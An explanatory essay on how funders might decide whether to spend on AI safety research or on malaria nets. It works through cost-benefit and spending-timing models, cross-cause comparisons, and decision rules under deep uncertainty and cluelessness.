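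In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers restated Jones's case for a wider audience in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. He compares AI safety to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. That is a bargain if a life is valued at $10 million, and he concludes that the country should spend much more on AI safety. The analogy explains the value of a statistical life well, but it doesn't help estimate effectiveness, because researchers can count the people airbags save but not the people AI safety spending would save. In Platypus Economics' *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, his producer asks whether AI safety can resemble an airbag, which doesn't make the car drive worse. This question is close to Lashkari's concern about separating safety from development.

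Wolfers, who discloses that Jones is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, also describes a bet from an earlier paper by Jones. AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. After forty years, people would have a two in three chance of having survived, and if they had, they would be about 45 times richer. The bet is worth taking if every 10% rise in income adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people become. It is a terrible bet if wealth eventually stops making life much better, though it may become attractive again if AI also cures diseases. Here the answer depends on how much a person 45 times richer than us would enjoy the extra money, and nobody can check that today either.

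### When to spend

A philanthropist who has set money aside for AI safety must decide how quickly to spend it. Waiting lets the money grow, but the money is no use if advanced AI arrives before it is spent. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision for a single funder who controls all the money in the field. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

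The funder can buy research or influence over the companies building AGI, and unspent money earns a return. Both purchases have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending adds 23% more research, and doubling spending on influence adds 15% more influence. Influence loses half its value in under three years. Together, research and influence determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. Money therefore achieves a lot in the middle of the curve and little at either end. The best spending schedule maximises the chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI could arrive.

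These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030:

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | AGI likely by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–7% |

The field was then spending at most 3% a year. The best spending rate varies about sevenfold across the table, but it is always above 3%. The conclusion that funders were spending too slowly is therefore much more robust than any particular estimate of the best rate.

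A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but slower spending if AGI is decades away, because the funder can then save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Someone who varied difficulty only in the 2030 case would get the direction of the effect wrong for both later dates.

Choosing the wrong spending rate doesn't always matter much. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises the discounted chance of success by 39% in the medium case with AGI by 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI by 2050. A funder who believed in the second case would therefore lose little by spending a constant 4%.

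The table uses best guesses for everything except timing and difficulty. Cook later treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain and looked for policies that do well on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best policy was about 8% before and 6% afterwards. These rates are near the bottom of the earlier range, which shows how much the higher rates depended on particular guesses. They still exceed 3%, but not by much, and Cook warns that he used few samples.

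Many of the model's inputs, of which there are about 40, are rough. Cook says he thought about each for "at least five minutes", sometimes no longer. He based the starting capital of $4 billion on a total of $32 billion held by donors sympathetic to the field, of which $17 billion belonged to FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model came out. Leaving out his money and keeping the same 15% share for AI gives about $2.3 billion, which is well within Cook's stated range of $1 billion to $15 billion, although he presumably didn't have such a collapse in mind when he set that range.

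The paper identifies its model's biggest weakness as leaving out research that other people pay for. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. The paper's comparison with current spending is out of date. Coefficient Giving spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021, less than a tenth of what it expects to commit in 2026. A funder today would need to rerun the model before concluding that the field is still spending too slowly.

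Even strong doubt about whether spending can affect how AGI goes doesn't change which spending schedule is best. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI will go well or badly whatever anyone does. Spending then matters only in the remaining 10% of cases, so the expected benefit of every schedule falls to a tenth and their ranking stays the same.

### Which cause to fund

Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause model to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk in one unit, years of healthy life per $1,000. Users supply a probability distribution for each input, and the software samples from all of them 150,000 times. Each time, it also picks the project's outcome at random. In most samples, a project to reduce existential risk makes no difference, because the catastrophe wouldn't have happened anyway or happens despite the project. In a few it saves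 humanity, and in some it causes an extinction that wouldn't otherwise have happened. By default, Rethink Priorities gives AI projects a "nontrivial" chance of backfiring in this way.

When users allow for a long future, the average result for a risk project swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. For example, if a hypothetical project prevents extinction in 1 draw out of 10,000 and causes it in 1 out of 20,000, a run of 150,000 draws contains about 15 rescues and 7 or 8 disasters. The size of the future varies enormously between draws, so one draw with an exceptionally large future can outweigh all the rest. In about one such case in three, that draw is a disaster, and the project looks harmful.

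Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes after billions of draws, so the expected value can be estimated despite the swings, given enough computing. But the average from a single run could be mostly the result of chance. The formula for the $10 million grant avoids this problem by multiplying by the probability of success instead of drawing successes at random.

How long humanity survives and how fast it settles space affect the result most, while the value of an individual life makes little difference. If the model includes even a small chance of rapid settlement, existential risk projects have a far higher expected value than everything else. To limit this, the default settings count only the first thousand years. Correlations between inputs could matter just as much, but the model draws each input independently. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire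 in worlds where humanity would spread quickly, risk reduction could have a hugely negative value. Nobody has shown that such a link exists, and it isn't obvious why it would.

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities avoids most of these difficulties by counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. She calls this the common-sense case for reducing existential risk, and tests it with twelve hypothetical projects that cost $100 million each. She gives each project a chance of having any effect, and a chance that the effect, if there is one, is good. In her most pessimistic scenario, a project has an 80% chance of no effect, an 11% chance of lowering the risk and a 9% chance of raising it.

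This table compares some of the projects with the alternatives when the funder cares only about averages:

| Project | Basis points removed per $1 billion, on average | Years of healthy life per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0.2 | 13 |
| Malaria nets | – | 19 |
| Scenario 2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| Scenario 3 | 0.8 | 88 |
| Scenario 4 | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 5 | 1.5 | 200 |
| Scenario 8 | 3.5 | 422 |
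| Scenario 7 | 7.2 | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | – | 1,132 |
| Scenario 10 | 72 | 8,525 |

Nets beat only the weakest project, so the switching threshold is between 0.2 and 0.3 basis points per $1 billion, or $3.3 billion to $5 billion per basis point. The running example's bar of $4 billion per basis point falls within that range, even though Duffy counts more people and a different set of benefits. The example's grant removes 0.5 basis points per $1 billion and would be a few times better than nets on her figures.

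Campaigns to get hens out of cages do better than all nine scenarios that Duffy considers possible (she calls scenarios 10 to 12 implausible). But this depends on how much a hen's suffering counts compared with a person's. Rethink Priorities' estimate of how good or bad a hen's life can be, relative to a human's, averages 0.29, assuming the hen is sentient. If it is between 0.01 and 0.04 instead, the campaigns fall from 1,132 years to 73 and do worse than seven of the nine scenarios. The bar for the $10 million grant seemed to be the best-measured number in the calculation only because the alternative was malaria nets. If the alternative is a campaign for hens and the higher estimate is right, the bar rises about sixtyfold, and the grant is far below it.

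### When the funder dislikes risk

Duffy also considers a funder who strongly dislikes making no difference or making things worse. To such a funder, a grant that lowers the risk but doesn't prevent a catastrophe has achieved nothing. Even a slight aversion of this kind makes spending nothing better than funding any project that, if it has an effect, has a 45% chance of doing harm. That includes six of the nine possible scenarios.

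Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same average, about ten times that of nets, but aversion affects them differently. Scenario 4 has a 90% chance of helping if it has any effect, and its value stays positive under small to moderate aversion. Scenario 5 would remove twice as much risk if it worked, but its chance of helping is only 55%, and slight aversion is enough to make its value negative.

Slight risk aversion has such a large effect because the probabilities are tiny. One standard rule for risk-averse choice takes the probability *P* of doing at least as well as some outcome and replaces it with something smaller, such as *P* to the power of 1.1. Suppose a grant has a one in a million chance of saving everyone and a one in two million chance of killing everyone. The grant saves lives on average, but this rule lowers the weight on saving everyone from 1 in a million to 0.25 in a million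 and raises the weight on killing everyone from 0.5 to 0.55 in a million, so the funder should refuse. The rule hardly changes the value of nets, because they save people almost for certain.

The result is different if the funder values a lower probability of catastrophe in itself, and dislikes only the uncertainty about whether the grant will lower it. Then projects with a 90% chance of having an effect, and a 90% chance of that effect being good, keep a high value. Scenarios 4, 6 and 7 can still be at least ten times as good as nets. So two risk-averse funders can accept the same numbers and still disagree about a grant, because one cares about whether it prevents a catastrophe and the other about how much it changes the probability of one.

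### What changed the answers

| Decision | Inputs varied | What changed the answer | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the United States should spend (Jones) | Risk, removable share, effectiveness, value of a life, years until the danger | A low risk combined with weak mitigation; putting costs and benefits in the same units | Any of the published changes to a single input |
| How fast to spend (Cook and Corlouer) | Nearly all of about 40 inputs | Timelines and difficulty, which moved the best rate between about 5% and 35% | The finding that 3% a year was too slow in 2022 |
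| Which cause, with a long future (Rethink Priorities) | Distributions chosen by the user | How long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads; which random draws came up | The value of an individual life |
| Which cause, over the next few generations (Duffy) | Size of effect, chance of harm, weight given to animals, attitude to risk | A 45% chance of harm with slight risk aversion; the weight given to hens | Low risk aversion, for projects very likely to help |

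### From a national budget to a single grant

Even if Jones's published figures were right, they wouldn't show that a donor should choose the $10 million grant over nets. At his baseline, $10 million removes about 1 in 4.5 million of the tractable risk, and the grant saves nine people worldwide in expectation, compared with 2,000 for nets. The country in his model can still justify spending 8% of its GDP on AI safety because it values each American life at $10 million, which is 2,000 times what a donor pays to save a life with nets.

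The price of a basis point varies enormously between the models, mostly because each modeller had to guess how much risk the money removes:

| Source | Approximate cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Jones, first dollar at the baseline | $900 billion |
| Duffy's nine possible scenarios | $140 million to $5 billion |
| The $10 million grant in the running example | $2 billion |
| NunoSempere's median for technical safety research | $27 million |
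| Cook and Corlouer, 10% more starting capital | $2.7 million |

The last figure comes from a test in which another $400 million raised the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%, and it applies only if the outcome depends on what funders do. At that price, $10 million saves 3 million expected lives. The highest price in the table is more than 300,000 times the lowest, so someone who wants a particular answer about the grant can find a published model that gives it.

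A national figure also covers a whole programme, which could include regulation, inspections and security for data centres, none of which a private donor can buy for $10 million. The programme could be worth its cost even if this team of researchers achieves nothing, or if another funder is already willing to pay them. The same problem arises with RAND's study of a national research programme and with Gan's model of a company that already has the computing power. A funder could take a value of *p* or *f* from such work after checking that the definitions match, but *e* has to come from evidence about the people applying for the money.

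A donor could just as easily make the reverse mistake of rejecting the grant because Jones's baseline, with the units corrected, gives no reason to spend anything on AI safety. His curve describes spending on the scale of trillions of dollars, and its shape was not chosen to fit the first $10 million. If a few projects are unusually good, a small funder can fund only those.

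## Choosing when the plausible range crosses the threshold

Buying nets is the better choice on the sceptic's numbers for the $10 million grant, and making the grant is better on the enthusiast's. If neither can show that the other is wrong, the funder still needs a rule for choosing. The best-known rules give different answers even in very simple cases.

Suppose the grant pays for research based on one theory of how advanced AI could go wrong. If the theory is right, the grant saves 10,000 expected lives, and if it is wrong, none. Malaria nets save 2,000 either way. The funder knows these figures and is unsure only whether the theory is right.

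### One grant under four rules

| Use of the $10 million | Theory right | Theory wrong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the grant | 10,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| All to nets | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| $8 million to the grant, $2 million to nets | 8,400 | 400 | 1,600 |

A funder who maximises *expected value* multiplies each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If the theory has a 30% chance of being right, the grant saves 3,000 lives on average and nets save 2,000, so the funder makes the grant. The switching probability is 20%, because 20% of 10,000 is 2,000.

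This rule works best over many independent decisions. If a funder made 100 such grants, each based on an unrelated theory, there would be only about a 1% chance that too few theories were right for the grants to beat nets. But many AI safety grants depend on the same few assumptions and could all fail together. The rule also needs a single probability, and a funder who says 30% may have no good reason to prefer it to 15%, which would reverse the choice.

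A funder who follows *maximin* compares the worst outcome of each option, without using probabilities, and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Here that option is nets, which save 2,000 lives in the worst case, against zero for AI safety. That guarantee is attractive to someone who has no idea whether the theory is right, but a funder who follows maximin would still buy nets if the theory were 99% likely to be right. The choice also depends on which possibilities the funder lists. If they include a world in which AI soon kills everyone whatever the funder does, the children under the nets die too, so the worst outcomes are about equally bad and maximin no longer favours either option.

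A funder who follows *minimax regret* makes the largest possible regret as small as possible. Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same situation. Buying only nets has a regret of 8,000 lives if the theory is right, and making only the grant has a regret of 2,000 if it is wrong. If the funder can divide the money, and each dollar does as much good as the last, giving a share *x* to the grant has a regret of 8,000 × (1 − *x*) if the theory is right and 2,000 × *x* if it is wrong. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 0.8. The funder therefore gives $8 million to the grant and $2 million to nets, for a regret of 1,600 lives whether or not the theory is right.

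This suits a funder who wants to avoid both wasting money and missing a great opportunity. But if the stranger with the perpetual motion machine says it would save all 8 billion people, and the funder accepts "the machine works" as one of the possibilities, the stranger gets all but about $2.50 of the $10 million, because the calculation doesn't include the probability that he is right.

Under minimax regret, an option that nobody chooses can also change the decision. Suppose the funder can't split the money, and a rival project appears that would save 11,000 lives if the theory is wrong and none if it is right. The largest regret is now 11,000 lives for the original grant, 10,000 for the rival and 9,000 for nets. The funder therefore buys nets, though it would have made the grant if the rival hadn't appeared.

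The last rule is for a funder who will say only that the probability is between 10% and 50%. Such a funder has *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probabilities that are all admissible. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses the *maximality rule*, under which one option is preferable to another only if it has a higher expected value at every probability in the set. An option is permissible if no alternative is preferable to it. The grant is expected to save 1,000 lives at 10% and 5,000 at 50%, which is fewer than nets at one end and more at the other, so the funder may choose either.

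The case for maximality is that the funder doesn't have to invent a preference the evidence doesn't support. However, only the ends of the range matter. If the range ran from 19% to 99%, nets would still be permissible, even though the grant is better at almost every probability in between. *A note against the maximality rule*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition, compares this to motivated reasoning, because anyone who wants to permit an option only has to find one plausible scenario that favours it.

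Maximality can also permit a series of choices that is certainly worse than another. Mogensen describes a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. In a grantmaking equivalent, one project saves 5,000 lives if AI advances quickly and none if it advances slowly, and another does the reverse. Each costs as much as nets that would save 2,000 lives. Funding both projects is certain to save 5,000 lives, while spending the same money on nets would save 4,000. But if the probability of fast progress could be anything from 10% to 90%, maximality permits a funder who considers the projects one at a time to reject both.

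Under a stricter rule, called Γ-maxmin, the funder chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. That option is nets, at 2,000 compared with 1,000. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

### Caution has no fixed direction

The common advice that an unsure funder should be cautious can support either option. In the running example, the baseline probability *p* was 1% and the plausible range went up to 25%. A funder who prepares for the worst by assuming 25% calculates that the grant saves 100,000 lives, so caution means spending more on AI safety. But the worst case could also be that none of the risk is removable. The tractable fraction *f* is then zero, the grant saves nobody, and caution means buying nets.

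Two pessimistic funders can disagree about a grant if one assumes the worst about the level of risk and the other about how much the grant would reduce it. Taking the worst value of every input doesn't settle the disagreement, because even a 25% risk doesn't justify spending if nobody can reduce it. Maximin counts against the grant because it is applied to what the funder's money achieves, not to how dangerous the world is. The risk-averse funders in Rethink Priorities' work disagreed for a similar reason, since some disliked making no difference and others disliked being unsure whether they had lowered the risk. Anyone who appeals to caution should therefore specify which number they are being cautious about.

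### What it would be worth to find out

Suppose that an oracle could tell the funder whether the theory is right before the money is spent. With a 30% chance that it is, the funder would make the grant 30% of the time and buy nets otherwise:

0.3 × 10,000 + 0.7 × 2,000 = 4,400 expected lives

Without the oracle, the best choice saves 3,000. The difference of 1,400 lives is the *value of perfect information*. At $5,000 a life, the oracle's answer would be worth up to $7 million, or 70% of the cost of the grant. All the gain comes from cases where the theory is wrong and the funder buys nets instead.

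Information is most valuable near the switching threshold. It would be worth 1,600 lives if the theory had a 20% chance of being right, but only 200 at 90% and 80 at 1%.

If the parameter is unverifiable, no research can give the funder this answer, so $7 million is only an upper limit on what research into the question could be worth. Real evidence is weaker. Suppose a pilot study succeeds 80% of the time if the theory is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The pilot has a 45% chance of succeeding. A success raises the probability that the theory is right from 30% to 53%, and a failure lowers it to 11%, so the funder makes the grant after a success and buys nets after a failure. This policy saves 3,500 lives on average, 500 more than the funder would save without the pilot, so the pilot is worth $2.5 million.

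A weaker pilot could be informative but have no value for the decision. If it succeeds 60% of the time when the theory is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, a failure lowers the probability that the theory is right only to about 26%. This is still above the 20% threshold, so the funder would make the grant whatever the result.

The first pilot could also help a funder who follows the maximality rule. A success would raise the range from 10%–50% to 23%–73%, entirely above the threshold, and the grant would become the only permissible choice. A failure would lower the original range to 3%–22%, which still just includes the threshold. The 80% and 30% are guesses too, because nobody can repeat the pilot in many worlds where the theory is right and count the successes.

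A funder can start giving before the evidence arrives by making a *staged grant*. It could pay $2 million now, which also covers the pilot, and decide about the other $8 million after seeing the pilot's result. If each dollar is equally effective, this saves 3,400 lives on average, 400 more than committing everything at once. But good researchers may not leave a secure job for a project that might lose its funding in a year. If this uncertainty about funding makes the project 16% less effective, the advantage of staging disappears.

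Staging only helps if the funder is willing to stop. By the time a pilot fails, the funder will know the researchers and will probably hear good reasons for giving them another year. It is therefore better to write down the conditions for the second payment before making the first. For example, the funder could require that a training method also reduce failures on tests the team has never seen. Other conditions can concern the field instead of the project. On the curve used earlier for returns to safety spending, the grant fell behind nets once others had added about $41 billion, and anyone can track that spending. Researchers will be tempted to aim for meeting the conditions rather than for safety, so the funder should keep some of the tests secret.

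### Looking for conditions in which the plan fails

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for cases in which people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the model. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail, instead of predicting the future and then choosing a plan.

The people involved first agree on the options, the uncertain inputs, the formula that connects them and what counts as success. For the $10 million grant, success could mean saving at least as many lives as nets would. Analysts then calculate the result for many combinations of inputs, without assigning probabilities to the combinations. The four values of *p* and four values of *e* from the earlier two-way table, with three values of *f* (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9), give 48 combinations. The grant matches or beats nets in 26 of them.

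Next comes scenario discovery, in which a computer searches for a short description of the failures, though here one can do it by hand. In 17 of the 22 failures, either *p* is 0.1% or *e* is 1 in 250,000, and the grant succeeds in only four combinations that fit this description. So the grant mostly fails if the risk is tiny or the research is nearly useless.

The analysts then try to improve the plan. The funder can't change the baseline risk, but could ask the researchers to work on something that would also help in a less dangerous world, such as protecting hospital computers from attack. If this saved 1,000 lives whatever happens with advanced AI, the number of failures would fall from 22 to 16. The analysts then repeat the process with the new plan.

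The funder considers probabilities only at the end, by asking how likely the remaining failures would have to be for nets to be the better choice. In the two-state case, the theory would have to be more than 80% likely to be wrong. People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above 80%.

RAND researchers have used the method with a water agency in southern California. They found that its long-term plan was most likely to fail if the climate became drier, less imported water was available and less rain reached the groundwater. Water managers can watch for these conditions, but the AI funder may never learn whether *p* was 0.1%, even though it can watch how the researchers it funds are doing.

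As with the two-way table, the number of failures depends on which values the analysts include. There may also be no plan that succeeds with all of those values. The method is most useful when the funder can still change the project, and much less useful when the funder is choosing between two fixed proposals.

### Trusting several crude models

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thinks the trouble often starts with relying on a single calculation. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which he wrote, distinguishes two ways of making a decision. In *sequence thinking*, a person makes a best guess for each step of one model and accepts the result. In *cluster thinking*, the person considers the choice from several perspectives and limits the weight of each according to how likely it is to survive further investigation.

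His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that researches how to improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker multiplies out the lives saved per dollar for each, then adjusts the results. The vaccine estimate falls by 50% twice, to a quarter of its original value. The space estimate falls by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, to 1/8,000 of its original value. Even after these cuts, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, and anyone who counts trillions of future people can easily get such a number.

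A cluster thinker would count the space calculation as one weak point in that charity's favour. They would have more confidence in expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities, which all favour vaccines. They would give an uncertain argument the same limited weight whether it implies that one cause is ten times better or 100,000 times better.

Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions from this approach. One wrong or missing number can ruin a long calculation, as happened when the running example left out the possibility of harm. Successful forecasters usually combine several models and distrust any that disagrees wildly with the rest. He also imagines a drunk person who has a clever argument for jumping from a height. The person can't fix the problem by adjusting the probabilities, because the same impaired judgement would choose the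 adjustments, so it is safer to limit what any clever argument can justify.

For the AI grant, the perspectives could include the formula, what AI researchers think of the risk, what people outside the field think of the project, and how similar projects have turned out. In the two-state case, the formula favours the grant by only 3,000 to 2,000, so a cluster thinker would probably buy nets unless the other perspectives favoured the grant too.

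The weakness of cluster thinking is that outsiders can hardly check it. Karnofsky admits that he often struggles to explain which perspectives he is using and how he weighs them, so a funder could choose the weights to suit a conclusion. Giving weight to what seems normal can also lead people to dismiss a good idea because it is strange. Karnofsky says he was at first too resistant to arguments about global catastrophic risks because he hadn't realised how much work had gone into them. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking than cluster thinking. He uses sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

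He also notes that the numbers dominating a single calculation are often those that people can learn least about, such as the value of colonising space, so sequence thinkers tend to keep arguing about them. A cluster thinker can work on many smaller questions, some of which can be answered. For the AI grant, the funder would probably learn more from calling people who have worked with the researchers than from thinking about *p* for another month.

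### Dividing the money between worldviews

Karnofsky later co-founded Coefficient Giving, which divides its money between several sets of assumptions instead of choosing the best one. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four "worldviews", which prioritise global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. They differ over facts, what kind of evidence to trust and whose welfare counts.

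Part of the case for diversifying is diminishing returns. On the earlier figures for doubling the grant, a funder with $20 million saves 5,000 lives by spending it all on AI safety, 4,000 by spending it all on nets, and 6,000 by dividing it equally. Even a funder who is certain of every number should therefore diversify. Diversifying also lets a large funder build knowledge in several fields and move money quickly if its views change.

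Coefficient Giving is more persuaded by another argument, that the worldviews probably can't be compared on a common scale, although it accepts that many philosophers would disagree. More evidence might show how much a hen suffers, but not how much its suffering matters compared with a child's. Coefficient Giving therefore bases each worldview's share on how credible it finds that worldview overall, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard.

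The objection to diversifying across worldviews is that it gives up a lot of good if one worldview is far better than the others. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist who backs the wrong cause doesn't go bankrupt, and so has less reason to play safe. Coefficient Giving agrees about risk, and says that smaller donors, or donors with strong convictions, can reasonably concentrate on one area.

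If a funder diversifies by setting aside a budget for catastrophic risks, the $10 million grant competes with other projects in that budget instead of with nets. The value of *p* no longer affects how the grant compares with other projects on the same AI risk. But someone still had to compare catastrophic risks with nets when deciding how large each budget should be, and no observation can show whether that decision was right.

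### When even the sign is unclear

The rules so far have treated nets as the safe choice, but some philosophers doubt this because an action's effects continue long after anyone stops measuring them. Mogensen retells a priest's story about a boy who rescued another child, supposedly Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about such effects. In *simple* cases, the unknown effects give no reason to prefer either option. Saving a drowning child might eventually bring a dictator to power, but so might letting the child drown, and someone standing by the river has no reason to think either is more likely. These possibilities cancel out in expectation. In *complex* cases, people have different kinds of reasons on each side and no agreed way of weighing them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction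 fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Mogensen thinks malaria nets are a complex case. Saving children may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. Studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population could produce more inventions but do more damage to the environment, and both could affect the risk of human extinction. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake and $10 million of nets changed that risk by one in a trillion, the expected effect would be 10,000 lives gained or lost, five times as many as the nets save directly.

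Mogensen therefore compares nets with Make-A-Wish, a charity that spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. If some admissible probabilities imply that nets do harm in the long run, then nets don't beat Make-A-Wish under all admissible probabilities. Someone who cares only about doing the most good may then give to either, according to the maximality rule.

Turning to AI safety doesn't help, because there is little evidence that such work has its intended long-run effects. Suppose the plausible values of *h*, the probability that the $10 million grant increases risk instead of reducing it, run from 30% to 70%. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the grant's expected effect ranges from 2 billion lives saved to 2 billion lost.

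Anthony DiGiovanni has developed a more general version of this argument in a series of essays, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. Jesse Clifton was the lead author of one of the essays that it builds on. DiGiovanni's argument relies on "unawareness", meaning that people haven't even thought of many of the outcomes that matter. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives it three premises:

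1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would find it better.
2. If they understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason, and shouldn't force themselves to make a best guess.
3. Their understanding of any action's total consequences really is that coarse.

If all three are true, impartial concern for everyone's welfare, now and in the future, gives no reason to choose the grant, nets or anything else. But people still have reasons to be honest, or to help a sick child, that don't depend on the total consequences.

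### Replies to cluelessness

One reply is to keep using a single probability, however shaky. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats cluelessness as having beliefs that would change easily with more thought. On this view, cluelessness is a reason to investigate further but not to stop comparing options. Someone who puts *h* at 49% can still calculate that the grant saves 100 million future lives on average. DiGiovanni answers that picking a number is too arbitrary, rather than too difficult, because nobody has a reason to choose 49% over 51%, which would mean 100 million lives lost on average.

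Others argue that the effects nobody has thought of should cancel out, since we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction is different from knowing that the good and bad effects are equal. People who think about the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a promising plan look bad. Each discovery should change what they expect from those they haven't yet found, so their expected effects wouldn't stay balanced.

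*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that we can't conclude from a question being very hard that nobody can form a reasonable expectation about it, however carefully they investigate. That conclusion is much stronger than the premise, and the essay considers it premature to settle in advance. This seems right as a warning, but knowing that careful investigation might someday provide an answer doesn't much help a funder who has to decide this year.

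One can also accept imprecise probabilities but reject maximality. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding explores whether a set of probabilities can support one option more than another even when that option isn't better at every probability in the set. In the two-state case, the grant is better at every probability between 20% and 50%, which is three quarters of the range. But measuring support by that fraction treats every part of the range as equally likely, which comes close to using a single probability of 30%.

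A different approach, which Clifton has helped to develop, is *bracketing*. The funder sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. For nets, this leaves the 2,000 people who don't die of malaria. If the funder can't tell whether the AI grant raises or lowers the risk, they set that effect aside too. This leaves no effects to count in the grant's favour, so the funder chooses nets. DiGiovanni accepts that someone who brackets should arguably prioritise causes with near-term benefits.

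Bracketing can give strange results, depending on how the funder divides up the effects. For example, a project might be certain to save 3,000 people in one country and kill 1,000 in another, without anyone knowing which country is which. A funder who considers each country separately can't tell whether the project helps or harms either one, and so ignores both effects, even though the project is certain to save 2,000 more people than it kills.

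A commenter on *Cluelessness* thinks the argument shouldn't affect anyone's decisions. If it is right, no option is better than any other, so people may as well do what would be best if it is wrong. But the best option then depends on where the argument goes wrong. Someone who rejects the second premise should make a best guess about all the consequences, which could favour the AI grant, while someone who rejects the first because they accept bracketing should probably buy nets.

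The debate is unresolved. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many of these funders and researchers write, held a competition for critiques of cluelessness, judged by Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it attracted 76 essays and that none significantly changed the judges' minds. Mogensen doesn't insist on maximality and is inclined to believe the usual recommendations about where to give, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

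A funder who counts only people alive now avoids much of the problem, because the distant future no longer outweighs everything else. Over the same range for *h*, from 30% to 70%, the grant in the running example then does anything from saving 1,600 people to killing 1,600. If nets reliably save 2,000 people alive today, they are better at every value in that range, so they are the clear choice even under the maximality rule.
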